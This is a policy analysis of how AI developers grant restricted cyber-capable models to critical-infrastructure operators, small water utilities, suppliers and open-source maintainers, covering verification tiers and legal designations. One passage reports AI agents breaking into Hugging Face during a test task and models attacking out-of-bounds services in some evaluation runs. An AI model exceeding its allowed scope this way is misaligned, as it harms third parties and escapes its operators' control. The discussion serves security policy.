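On 10 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Euronews reported in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) that this was three months after Anthropic released the model to selected partners. By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

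Regnier said in The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) that ENISA had received OpenAI's latest models earlier, including GPT-6 Astra. The long wait was therefore only for Anthropic's Mythos. The US restriction probably explains why the delay began, but the reports don't explain why it lasted more than two months after Annex A.

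ENISA got access through negotiations between the EU and Anthropic, and no public account mentions NIS2 or the CER directive as a factor. Its access does not extend to the operators those laws cover. In September, a German hospital that had registered as an essential entity had no better claim to Mythos 5 than one that had failed to register.

### The autumn programmes

In September OpenAI gave priority to the small organisations in the executive order's examples. It committed $1 billion worldwide to subsidised access to its Daybreak cyber models and products, along with training and technical support, and aimed to have recipients use the subsidised access within six months. The American part, Daybreak for America, gives priority to operators of essential services, including water systems and electric grids, and to state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits, open-source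 maintainers and others with limited security resources.

This rule selects organisations by what they do and how little they can spend on security. NIS2 and the proposed US reporting rule, by contrast, treat large size as a reason to include an organisation. Under OpenAI's description, the invented water supplier with 18 staff would be among the first to get access, and a mall owner with $200 million in revenue would probably not qualify.

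Priority still does not guarantee access. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* asks applicants what they protect and how the credits would help, and states that applying guarantees neither eligibility nor access to a model. OpenAI has not published a method for ranking a small water system against a community bank. When it announced the programme, about 2,000 approved "organizations and workspaces" already used Daybreak. That is ten times the size of Glasswing in June, but the comparison is imprecise because one organisation may have several workspaces and the permissions differ.

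OpenAI also started a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which provides threat intelligence and other help to thousands of US public-sector organisations, including utilities, public hospitals and schools. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes a first group of public-sector and water-system defenders who will get access and training. Axios cautioned in *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* that many operators also need more workers who understand the physical systems they defend.

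In October, Anthropic set up three levels of access that security teams can apply for, and Glasswing's members moved into one called Specialized Access (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Two days later, on 8 October, the company launched the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program. Anthropic (2026) conceded in the announcement that Glasswing had uncovered many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

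Despite its name, the new programme starts with companies that serve infrastructure operators rather than the operators themselves. It has eleven founding partners: the consultancies Accenture, Booz Allen Hamilton, Deloitte and PwC; the security companies CrowdStrike, Dragos, Insane Cyber, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks; and the equipment makers Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. They receive Anthropic's models, on-site engineers and threat research, and use them to find and fix flaws in their customers' systems. Rockwell, whose equipment the Iran-backed hackers had targeted, can now use the models to examine products that operators can't repair themselves.

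This is a sensible answer to the complaint from the spring, because a utility with no security staff gets more from a firm that knows its equipment than from its own access to a model. But it only helps utilities that are customers of one of these firms. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, noted that Anthropic had not said whether the partners would get the models free or who would pay for the computing. It was also unclear how the partners would test and install fixes without interrupting service.

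Anthropic called the partners a "small cohort of providers" from which it would learn what works. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, reports that the company had also offered models and technical support directly to more than half of the US states and to large infrastructure operators. Johnson does not report how many accepted.

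### How much a designation mattered

Annex A is the only legal act in this sequence that clearly determined which organisations could use a model. Its legal force came from export controls, and nothing published suggests that belonging to one of the sixteen sectors was enough for an organisation to be listed.

Officials may have consulted other lists privately. CISA's list of about 100 priority companies would have been a natural starting point, and it is close in size to Annex A. The similar size is weak evidence that officials used it, because Annex A included government agencies and CISA described its list in November as a basis for talks with companies. If the government drew on one of its confidential lists, a designation helped some companies without their competitors knowing.

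In the developers' programmes, "critical infrastructure" mostly described the people and services that the tools were supposed to protect. It covered Netskope's customers, American Water, rural hospitals and Accenture's clients. No developer published a definition that applicants could use to tell whether they counted as critical infrastructure. Anthropic's June criterion would have worked just as well without the term, because it was based on the harm from an attack on an organisation's code.

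The term "critical infrastructure" probably influenced priorities. Operational technology companies could point out that a programme to protect critical infrastructure had left out the people who run it, and each developer's later programmes gave more attention to power and water. But the term's influence works through argument and publicity, and a small utility can't demand a place in a programme because a developer's press release used the word "critical".

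OpenAI's pilot with MS-ISAC comes closest to using an existing list. MS-ISAC could confirm an applicant's membership without anyone having to interpret a statute. However, membership is not a legal designation, and OpenAI has not explained how it and MS-ISAC will choose the first group from thousands of members.

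## Checking that an applicant is what the list says

NIS2 covers organisations, but individual people log in to an AI account and type the requests. A developer that wanted to accept NIS2 status, or any other designation, would need several steps between the legal category and a working account:

1. identify the legal entity that is applying
2. confirm its status
3. confirm that the person applying may act for it
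4. check its own security
5. limit what it may do with the model
6. withdraw access if necessary

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that cover most of these steps, though neither requires a designation from every applicant. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is the more useful case here because one of its tiers uses infrastructure status as evidence.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's public models have safeguards that block most cyber work, and the Cyber Verification Program relaxes them for approved users. The program began with a single level of access, which Anthropic replaced with three tiers on 6 October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the rules for these tiers.

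| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
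| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks | None |

A red team is a group that attacks an organisation's systems with its permission, to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Red Team Access is for companies' own red teams and penetration testing firms. Specialized Access is for the few teams that need to run high-risk tests on systems such as power grids, flight software and the networks that carry payments between banks. Some activities are forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system with traffic until it fails) and physical damage.

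All three tiers include the Mythos models. In April Anthropic gave Mythos to about 50 organisations, but since October an independent researcher with a paid plan has been able to apply and expect an answer within two days. The published rules limit the number of users in each organisation but not the number of organisations. So Anthropic's hard decision is now less about who gets the model than about which dangerous tasks each user may do with it.

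### What can fail at each step

In a company group, it is hard to identify the right legal entity. Suppose one subsidiary of a power company owns the grid and holds the NIS2 registration, while another employs the security staff. Anthropic asks for an organisation's legal name, address and business registration number, and wants the name on the evidence to match the applicant's. If the security subsidiary applies, the NIS2 registration is in the other subsidiary's name. If the grid subsidiary applies, the people who would use the model work for a different company. An impostor can also copy a registration number from a public company register, so a correct number proves only that the company exists.

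An applicant's status is easy to confirm if a public register lists the applicant. Otherwise the developer must rely on documents, and some of the most important lists are secret. Anthropic prefers links that it can check independently. Where no public link exists, it accepts a complete, dated document, but warns that a screenshot usually won't be enough. Even a genuine document can be out of date if the company has since sold its power stations, or wrong if the company registered under NIS2 after misreading the law.

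The person applying may really work for the company but have no permission to apply on its behalf. Anthropic accepts an organisation's application only from an owner or administrator of its account, and verifies that person's identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. OpenAI lets any employee start an application but requires an administrator to approve and submit it. These checks establish who controls the account, which in a small company may just be whoever set it up. When a company wants to use Claude in security services for its customers, Anthropic also asks for the name and title of a company officer who approves the plan. A developer could ask every organisation for the same thing.

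The applicant's own security matters because anyone who breaks into its account can use the model. For Defense Access, an organisation must attest that its users need more than a password to log in and that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days. (An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use the model, and anyone who steals the key can use it too.) From 15 December Anthropic will require logins that resist phishing and will no longer accept long-lived keys in this tier. Red Team applicants must also attest that they run background checks on staff, use devices they control and restrict outgoing network traffic.

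An attestation is only the applicant's word. Anthropic can enforce some of the requirements itself, because its console keeps a workspace inactive until the settings comply. But it can't tell from those settings whether a company checked an employee's background.

Limits on use can be too loose or too rigid. On Anthropic's Team plans, approval covers every user in the organisation, including people who do no security work. On its developer console, every administrator counts towards the limit for the two higher tiers. A power company with 70 testers and five administrators would fill all 75 Red Team places. If it added one more tester, every workspace would lose its special access, perhaps in the middle of a test, until the company was back within the limit.

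The model can also exceed its limits when the user has done nothing wrong. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while pursuing a task in a test environment (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). OpenAI later built a test in which a model gets a difficult assignment and must leave easily hacked services around it alone. Without special safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked something out of bounds in 5.51% of runs, and its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, did so in 0.07%. OpenAI observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber when it had the instructions. This is a large improvement, but the test covers one kind of situation, and a single violation on a live power grid could be serious.

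A developer can withdraw access for misuse only if it notices the misuse, so it has to keep some record of what users do. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in the programme except exempt organisations. A list of a defender's unrepaired flaws may therefore be stored on another company's servers. Participants may also object to how a developer uses the records. In *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*, Johnson (2026) describes the anger when OpenAI told members that it would use data from some defenders' personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, then said that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

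A developer can also withdraw access by mistake. OpenAI found a technical error in its identity checks, removed access from the affected individual accounts and told their owners to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks that led to it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, but reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Withdrawing access only stops future use, so a criminal keeps any exploit they have already written with the model.

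### Where infrastructure status counts

Anthropic recommends Defense Access for most infrastructure operators but doesn't require them to prove that they operate infrastructure. They go through the same identity and security checks as any other company, and describe their security work.

Status matters most in Red Team Access, and only for operators with their own red team. Any company applying for an in-house team must provide

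- proof that it has a security programme,
- the team's name, leader and approximate size,
- confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and
- evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certifications, published research or a redacted test report.

Infrastructure operators get one extra way to meet the first requirement, proof of a security programme. Other companies can use the cybersecurity section of their latest annual report, a current certificate or audit report under a recognised security standard, or a paid bug bounty (a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least a year. An infrastructure operator can instead cite a "sector security obligation", which presumably means a law or regulation that requires it to protect its systems.

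Operators must also supply their "sector registry listing", so a grid operator with a security certificate needs one more document than a software company with the same certificate. Anthropic doesn't give a reason for this requirement. It may want to be sure that a team planning to attack a power grid really belongs to the company that runs one.

Anthropic's guide doesn't define either term. A bank can probably link to its regulator's public register, but a US company in "critical manufacturing" may have no such register. A European company could perhaps upload confirmation of its NIS2 registration.

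The sector security obligation is weak evidence because it only shows that a company ought to have a security programme, and it applies equally to companies that ignore it. A security certificate is stronger evidence because the auditor who issued it has at least examined the company. Anthropic reduces the risk by also asking for evidence about the team and the tests, so an operator can't get access based on the obligation alone.

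For Specialized Access, Anthropic states that operating critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an organisation. The applicant must show that it has permission to test such systems and describe the work it can't do with Red Team Access. Infrastructure matters mainly as the target of the test, so a team that tests grid controllers may have a stronger case than a power company that only needs to patch its computers.

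Anthropic reviews every application for this tier together with the US government. It doesn't explain what officials contribute, but they could in principle check whether an American operator is on one of the government's confidential lists. A French grid operator would face the same joint review, so US officials would help decide whether it could use the tool, whatever its status in France.

### How OpenAI vets applicants

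OpenAI began its programme with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), two months before Glasswing. In May OpenAI described it as an "identity and trust-based framework". The programme now runs under the Daybreak name and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work and accepts individuals and organisations, while Daybreak Red is for advanced testing and normally accepts only organisations.

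When deciding what access to approve, OpenAI considers

- whether it can verify the applicant's identity and trustworthiness,
- the risks,
- what the applicant intends to do, and
- how far the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company first submits an intake form, then completes a "Know Your Business" check with an outside firm, Persona. OpenAI then does its own checks of the company's eligibility and suitability. If OpenAI approves the company, an administrator still has to turn on access for particular users or projects.

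The tier of access greatly affects which requests a model will complete. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often models comply with advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95%. A rule that gave every essential entity "access" without naming a tier would not determine whether those entities could get help with such requests.

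OpenAI's four published factors don't include designation. A water company could mention its designation to show why its work matters, but the last factor, read literally, seems to favour applicants who help many others, such as security firms and maintainers. But in November OpenAI gave defenders of critical infrastructure their own Red group, so infrastructure now has a formal place in its programme too. Riley's report of the change doesn't give the group's entry conditions.

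Anthropic's approach is easier for applicants to prepare for, because Anthropic publishes a list of documents for each kind of Red Team applicant, though having the right documents doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI's broader factors leave more room for a good applicant with unusual evidence, but a rejected applicant will find it harder to work out what to change.

Authorities could also use official registers to check an applicant's network addresses. GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newest model, requires separate approval even within Red, and by default OpenAI accepts API requests for it only from addresses it has approved in advance. NIS2 authorities already collect the IP ranges of registered organisations, so with an organisation's consent, an authority could confirm that the addresses the organisation gave OpenAI match those in the register. A thief with a stolen key would then also have to break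 into the organisation's network. No authority appears to offer this check.

### What a designation shows

At best, a designation shows that a breach of the organisation would matter to other people. That is useful because a developer can't easily measure the consequences of a failed substation or a closed hospital. Four other things a developer needs to know require separate evidence.

Being on a critical-infrastructure list doesn't show competence, since a designated company may employ thousands of people and have nobody who can tell a real flaw from a false alarm. A certification or a past test report is better evidence, but only for the people who worked on it. Anthropic therefore lets organisations add only members of the named team to the two higher tiers.

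A designation also doesn't make a company's accounts secure. Regulators can list a company with poor security and then make it improve, but an AI developer needs the company to improve before it grants access.

An applicant's authority over the systems it wants to test is harder to check. A grid operator may own its substations but monitor them through a cloud service that belongs to the equipment maker. Being a critical-infrastructure operator doesn't give it the right to attack that service, and a careless test might disrupt other customers. Both developers require users to own the systems they test or to have permission from someone who can give it. The developer usually can't check permission for every target, so it relies on users being honest and on being able to trace misuse afterwards.

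Finally, a designation applies to an organisation, and an employee of a designated hospital could still sell an exploit. The background checks that some critical entities can request under the CER directive are more relevant to this risk than the designation. But these checks cover a person's past, so developers also need to limit the number of users and watch for unusual activity.

### Five applicants

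Suppose five invented European applicants want early access:

- A power grid operator has 3,000 staff, secure accounts and 12 certified testers. It has registered as an essential entity.
- A water utility has 30 staff, a turnover of €6 million and 12,000 customers with no other supply. Its accounts are secure, and its one IT manager can investigate alerts and install patches.
- A penetration testing firm has 20 staff, four of them certified testers, and a turnover of €3 million. Its accounts are secure, and it works for hospitals and power companies.
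- A maintainer looks after an open-source library for compressing data, which thousands of products use. She logs in with a hardware security key.
- A hospital group has 6,000 staff and has registered as an essential entity. Its IT department shares passwords, and it has no testers.

The status-only rule admits every organisation that NIS2 covers and nobody else. Under the combined rule, which borrows from the two developers' requirements, applicants must show that other people depend on their systems, code or services. A designation is enough to show this, but other evidence is also accepted. Applicants must also have secure accounts, authority over whatever they want to examine and someone able to do the work. Their level of access depends on what they plan to do.

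| Applicant | Covered by NIS2? | Status-only rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid operator | Yes, as an essential entity | Admit | Admit, with offensive testing for its 12 testers |
| Water utility | No, unless its government identifies it | Reject | Admit for defensive work |
| Penetration testing firm | No, too small | Reject | Admit for tests that its clients authorise |
| Maintainer | No | Reject | Admit for defensive work on her library |
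| Hospital group | Yes, as an essential entity | Admit | Reject until it secures its accounts |

The rules give the same result only for the grid operator, which they all admit, but the status-only rule doesn't specify how much access it should get. Whether the status-only rule admits the water utility depends on which list the developer uses, since the utility serves enough people to qualify under the proposed US incident-reporting rule.

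The penetration testing firm may need more than one approval. Anthropic would accept a small firm without well-known credentials if it had been in business for at least a year, published information about its services, employed two certified testers and could document recent client work. That approval would cover only the firm's own systems. To work for a hospital, it would need a second approval for a "managed service", in which its staff use the model and the hospital receives only the finished results. OpenAI likewise limits ordinary Daybreak access to internal work and refers companies that serve customers to a separate partner programme.

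Rejecting the hospital group is the hardest result to defend, because an attack on it could endanger patients. But someone who stole one of its shared passwords could use the model to look for flaws in every other hospital's software. A managed service would be a reasonable compromise. The testing firm could examine the group's systems and explain what to repair first, while the group replaced its shared logins and prepared to apply again.

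These cases are invented to bring out the differences between the rules, so they can't show how often the rules would disagree about real applicants. The combined rule is also slower. Anthropic's Red Team reviews already take longer than the two-week target because of high demand, and each one requires somebody to read certificates and test reports. The developer could use designations to manage that queue by reviewing designated applicants first, once they had passed the basic security checks. A mistake in the register would then delay an organisation without shutting it out.

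## Small operators and small suppliers

The size rules in NIS2 and the proposed US incident-reporting rule leave out organisations whose failure would hurt people. These include small operators, such as rural water systems, and small companies that write the software larger operators depend on.

### Counting the excluded water systems

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treats a water system as public if it has at least 15 connections or serves an average of at least 25 people on at least 60 days a year. The EPA counts over 148,000 of these systems in the country, including some that serve only a school or a campground. About 50,000 are community water systems, which supply the same people all year. They provide drinking water to about 90% of the population, according to the EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*.

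The proposed reporting rule would cover anyone who owns or operates a community water system "for a population greater than 3,300 people", as quoted in comments to CISA by AMWA (2024), an association of large water agencies. *The 50,000 Utility Problem, and What Florida Looks Like From Inside It*, by the blogger fieldsofthought90, cites EPA statistics that set the line between large and small systems higher, apparently at 10,000 people. About 4,200 large systems serve more than 82% of the nearly 300 million people on community water, and the other 46,800 serve the rest.

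These figures are enough to work out a minimum for the number of systems below the 3,300 cutoff:

- The 46,800 smaller systems serve at most 18% of 300 million people, or 54 million.
- Those 54 million people could fill at most 54,000,000 ÷ 3,300 ≈ 16,400 systems with more than 3,300 customers each.
- At least 46,800 − 16,400 = 30,400 systems must therefore serve 3,300 people or fewer.

The cutoff excludes at least 60% of community water systems. The real share is probably well above that, because the calculation allocates no customers to the smallest systems. The excluded systems serve fewer than 54 million people, since that total also includes everyone on systems serving 3,300 to 10,000 people.

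A few of the excluded systems might still be covered by the rule, for example if they belong to a company that passes the size test. A small town that runs its own system probably wouldn't be. According to AMWA, apart from water and wastewater systems, the proposal generally covers municipal service providers only if they serve more than 50,000 people.

The 46,800 smaller systems serve an average of about 1,150 people each, so a developer that ranked operators individually would put nearly all of them at the bottom. That ranking makes less sense when an attacker can use the same method on many systems. In late July 2026, intruders hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, and about 12 states then reported similar activity, according to SiliconANGLE's *DEF CON hackers launch Water Watch Center to defend small water utilities* (2026). Officials suspected Iranian involvement but had not confirmed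 it. CISA observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector that month, as SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* reported. Shutting down 100 of the smaller systems, at their average size, would cut off water to about 115,000 people, as many as live in a medium-sized city.

The same proposal treats small hospitals better. It covers hospitals with at least 100 beds, and CISA explains on govinfo that larger hospitals are more likely to have cyber expertise and to be able to report an incident while dealing with it. Most "critical access hospitals" are small and rural, but the proposal covers them too because they are typically the only source of emergency care in their area. A small water system is usually its customers' only source of tap water, yet the water criterion makes no such exception. CISA's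 reason for preferring larger operators also makes more sense for reporting than for early access, since operators that lack expertise should get more help.

### Mussington's argument

David Mussington, a former CISA official, objected in HSToday that "Project Glasswing protects the protected". The first partners, such as Apple and CrowdStrike, already had some of the best security teams. Mussington argues that better defenses matter most for the smaller operators Glasswing left out, which run physical equipment that adversaries want to disrupt. Giving the model only to the strongest defenders therefore widens the gap between them and everyone else.

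He proposes reaching the small operators through the sector risk management agencies, such as the EPA for water. He writes that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the National Security Council could decide on this together without redesigning Glasswing. The agencies already exist, so this could be quick to start. But the EPA could hardly vet 50,000 water systems one by one, so it would have to pick some or rely on other organisations that know them.

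The charge that Glasswing "protects the protected" is also a little unfair, since small utilities can install the patches its partners write for Windows and Linux. Mussington's objection is stronger for industrial equipment.

Mussington also gives a reason to hurry. In spring 2026, frontier models completed an average of 1.3 out of 7 steps in realistic attacks on industrial control systems, because their training had included little about the specialised protocols these systems use. He expected attackers to close that gap and proposed that governments move from monitoring to active defense when the average reaches 4. Newer models may already do much better than 1.3. But in the spring, the same lack of knowledge would also have made the models less useful to a utility trying to protect its pumps.

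The June executive order named rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get help, and community banks have campaigned for access. How much a place on a list would help such an operator depends on what it could do with the model.

### Whether a small utility could use the tool

Mussington himself says these operators have no security teams able to deploy and run such tools. Geller (2026) likewise reports in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* that rural water systems usually have no security experts on staff and are severely short of money. Jake Braun, a co-founder of the volunteer group DEF CON Franklin, told Cybersecurity Dive about a utility with two employees, one of whom also ran the town's Fourth of July parade. Braun said the group could send them alerts all day, but "there's nobody to go do anything with it".

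The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* describes a pilot of a free course, sponsored by Microsoft, on passwords, software updates, phishing and safe file storage. The organisers hoped to engage up to 200 small and medium-sized utilities. Only 72 began the course and 43 finished it, although most had a free coach. The course was meant to take about six weeks, but most participants needed much longer because of staff shortages and scheduling. When the institute asked why they might not act on the training, respondents most often cited a lack of security staff (26 responses), money (24) and guidance (13).

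Of the 72 utilities that volunteered for a basic course, 29 didn't finish it. The average utility probably has even less time for security, and judging whether a flaw reported by an AI model is real is much harder than writing a password policy. Many small operators would therefore probably leave a frontier model unused.

Some of the pilot's results were also encouraging. At East Rio Hondo, a rural Texas utility with about 9,300 customers, the person in charge of the course had no previous cybersecurity training but taught the staff to handle phishing emails. Completion rates were similar for small, medium and large utilities. A minimum or maximum size may therefore be a poor way to tell which utilities have time to use a new tool.

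Repair is another obstacle. Old control systems often don't work with modern security methods, and replacing them takes money and planning that weaker utilities often lack, according to the Water Sector Cybersecurity Task Force's *Securing the Future of Water* (2025). A guest on a Scientific American podcast explained that many utilities don't know which devices are on their networks. These utilities would need an inventory before they could ask a model to check anything.

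Defending against the July attacks didn't necessarily require a model like Mythos either. CISA found that attackers most often got in through programmable logic controllers (the small computers that run pumps and valves) that utilities had connected directly to cellular modems. The first repair is to take the controller off the open internet, which a technician can do by finding the modem and changing the connection.

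A more capable model could do some of the missing staff's work, such as sorting serious flaws from false alarms. But somebody would still have to decide whether to stop a pump to install a patch. I expect a place on an eligibility list to change very little for the two-person utility.

### Reaching small operators through someone else

Several programmes help small operators without asking each one to qualify for a restricted model.

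| Route | Example | Who holds the tools | Who pays | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed security firms | Water Watch Center | Five security firms | Grants | More than 100 systems have made contact |
| Information-sharing centre | Free WaterISAC membership | The centre, which passes on information | Free to utilities for 12 months | No figures |
| Government shared service | Gold Eagle | The government and its partners | Not stated | No figures |
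| Credits | Anthropic's state and local programme | The government that applies | Anthropic, up to $15 million | One state found over 40 flaws |
| Federal water pilot | Project Watershed 250 | Thirteen technology companies | Free to utilities, funding not stated | None yet |
| Reversed size threshold | Cloudflare's free services | The operator | Cloudflare | No figures |

DEF CON Franklin and the National Rural Water Association launched the Water Watch Center in August 2026 for utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people. A security firm installs monitoring software on the utility's network. When the software detects a possible attack or vulnerability, the firm alerts the utility and sends a report. The utility can then fix the problem itself or ask a volunteer for help. The volunteers make the program more useful to a two-person utility than alerts alone would be.

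By November the center was helping utilities in 26 states, and more than 100 systems had contacted it, according to Teale's *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (2026). That is about 0.2% of those eligible, since The Record's *Water utilities group partners with DEF CON offshoot for Water Watch Center* reports that 91% of more than 50,000 community systems are below the 10,000 limit. Some of the 100 may only have asked for information. DEF CON Franklin had recruited 450 volunteers, about one for every 100 eligible utilities. Braun wants to add tens of thousands of utilities, but he expects the federal government will eventually have to pay. Connecting each utility to the monitoring service has been one of the most expensive steps.

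The center offers network monitoring rather than a frontier model, but an AI developer could use the same arrangement and vet five security firms instead of 45,000 utilities. Anthropic did something similar with the partners in its October infrastructure programme. However, an attacker who broke into one of the firms might reach all of its customers.

Information-sharing centres are cheaper to expand but do less for each member. In July, WaterISAC (2026), the water industry's centre, began offering 12 months of free membership to eligible members of the rural water association that serve fewer than 10,000 people. Braun says utilities often struggle to carry out the guidance such centres publish. The centres may be more useful for recruiting utilities and confirming who they are. In the Cyber Readiness Institute's pilot, over half of the utilities recruited by an association finished the course,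 compared with a third of the others.

OpenAI's pilot with MS-ISAC, the centre for state and local bodies, goes further by giving some defenders access to models. But MS-ISAC has lost federal funding, so a developer that relied on it would also need to consider how the centre will pay its staff.

A government shared service would send findings to operators, who wouldn't need to run the model themselves. The clearinghouse ordered in June, now named Gold Eagle, started on 14 July and uses models such as Mythos to send defenders prioritised information about threats and repairs, according to S&P Global (2026). S&P Global also reports a warning from Michael Coe of the public power association APPA that industry and government must be able to produce and apply fixes as quickly as the models find flaws. CISA, which is helping to set up the clearinghouse, had lost more than a thousand staff by June,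 Cybersecurity Dive reported. A small utility could therefore have a better list of problems and still have nobody to fix them.

Anthropic's credits give state and local governments more control, because the governments run the models themselves. Smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each, and there may be places for large special districts that run services such as water or power. According to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*, the credits pay for publicly available models rather than Mythos, and participants also get training and weekly support. If every recipient took the full $100,000, the money would cover 150 governments.

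Anthropic said that one state's security team had used its products to find more than 40 vulnerabilities in a matter of hours. That is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how small operators would fare, because a state has a security team to check and repair the vulnerabilities. A town's water department could benefit if the town applied and had someone to do that work. A privately owned water system would not qualify as a government.

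Project Watershed 250, which the White House launched in Texas on 31 August, is closer to what the training pilot's organisers recommended. Participating utilities get security assessments and hands-on help with repairs, according to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026). The project lasts six months, and officials intend to use its lessons when they consider other states. Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems, so the project's organisers will probably also have to choose among them, but they have not published selection criteria.

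The companies supplying the services include Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and Palo Alto Networks, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems*. All four were among Glasswing's first partners. This partly answers Mussington, because companies that were already well protected are now helping small utilities. The answer would be stronger if the companies reported whether they use Mythos in Texas and how many flaws they have repaired.

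In *Protecting Critical Infrastructure for Free*, the internet security company Cloudflare offers free services with no time limit to US infrastructure operators, public utilities and government agencies with 50 employees or fewer. NIS2 generally covers organisations with 50 or more staff, so the two rules select almost opposite groups. Cloudflare's offer would cover the invented water supplier with 18 staff but not the hospital group with 400.

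The offer covers website protection and tools that check users before they reach internal systems, but not an AI model. The user-checking tools could help a utility require a proper login for remote connections, if someone sets them up. The published conditions don't define critical infrastructure. They also don't mention parent companies, so a 40-person subsidiary of a rich industrial group might qualify, whereas NIS2 would count the group's staff as well.

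A developer could combine a reversed threshold with a managed service, as the Water Watch Center does. Being small would make a utility eligible for help, and a security firm with trained staff would have access to the model on the utility's behalf. This avoids giving a powerful model to an organisation that can't supervise it. It costs more than adding names to a list, because somebody has to pay the firm for as long as the utility needs help.

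### Suppliers that could use the tool themselves

The objection about missing staff is much weaker for small software companies, because they employ programmers who know the code and can write the patch.

Suppose the pump-software company is in the EU, with 25 staff, a turnover of €5 million and a balance sheet of €3 million. Forty large water companies use its product to control their pumps. NIS2 covers all 40 as essential entities, but it does not cover the supplier. An attacker who inserted malicious code into one of the supplier's updates could reach all of them.

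The directive doesn't list writing software, so if the supplier does only that, it would stay outside even with 60 staff, and its government couldn't bring it in individually. If the supplier also ran its customers' control systems remotely, it might count as a managed service provider, and its government could then bring it in despite its size.

NIS2 also requires the 40 water companies to manage security risks from their direct suppliers. They will probably write security requirements into their contracts with the software company, which would then bear some of the cost of complying with the directive without gaining the status that would qualify it for early access under a list-based test.

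A developer could fix this by letting covered operators nominate their suppliers. The water companies know whose software runs their pumps, and 40 nominations for the same small company would be good evidence that many people depend on it. The developer would have to keep the nominations secret, as governments do with their short lists, and check that customers hadn't nominated a supplier only as a favour.

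The supplier may not need a nomination for defensive work, because it can already apply for Anthropic's Defense Access without infrastructure status. If Anthropic limited access to NIS2 entities, the 40 water companies could still apply, but the supplier that can repair their software could not.

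## Open-source projects and independent researchers

Unlike the pump-software company, an open-source project often has no legal entity, employees or accounts, and consists only of public code and the people who work on it. NIS2 and the sixteen US sectors focus on organisations that provide services such as electricity or banking. Removing the size threshold from NIS2 would bring in the water supplier with 18 staff, but not a free software library that two volunteers maintain, because publishing code is not one of the listed services.

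Independent researchers fit the lists even less well. They look for flaws in software that other people write and run, often in return for a bug bounty. They don't operate any system whose failure would hurt the public, so an infrastructure regulator has no reason to designate them, no matter how many serious flaws they find.

### Stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a 2024 EU regulation on the security of products that contain software, gives some open-source organisations, but not individuals, the legal status of "open-source software steward". OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* quotes the definition of a steward as a "legal person, other than a manufacturer" that provides sustained support for specific open-source products intended for commercial use and ensures their viability.

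The act's treatment of a person or organisation depends mainly on who is responsible for the code and whether they make money from it.

| Who | Position under the CRA |
|---|---|
| Company that sells open-source software | Manufacturer, with full duties |
| Foundation that supports a library used in commercial products | Steward, with light duties |
| Volunteer who earns nothing from her own library | Outside |
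| Programmer who contributes to someone else's project | Outside |
| Researcher who reports flaws | Outside |

The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires a steward to have a cybersecurity policy that covers how developers handle and fix vulnerabilities. The steward must also cooperate with the authorities that supervise products and, depending on its role in development, report flaws that attackers are exploiting. The European Commission explains that authorities can't impose administrative fines on stewards that break these rules.

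Steward status has an advantage over NIS2 as an eligibility list because it concerns the people who look after code. A steward must document its policy "in a verifiable manner", so an AI developer could ask to see it. One steward can also represent many projects. OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's open-source security group, presents itself and the foundation as stewards that can take on the legal work for their projects.

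The status would still leave out most projects. A working group that includes Microsoft, Siemens and Red Hat wrote a white paper on stewards. According to heise's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the group thinks most open-source projects have no steward because no company or foundation supports them. The invented maintainer's data-compression library would have no steward either.

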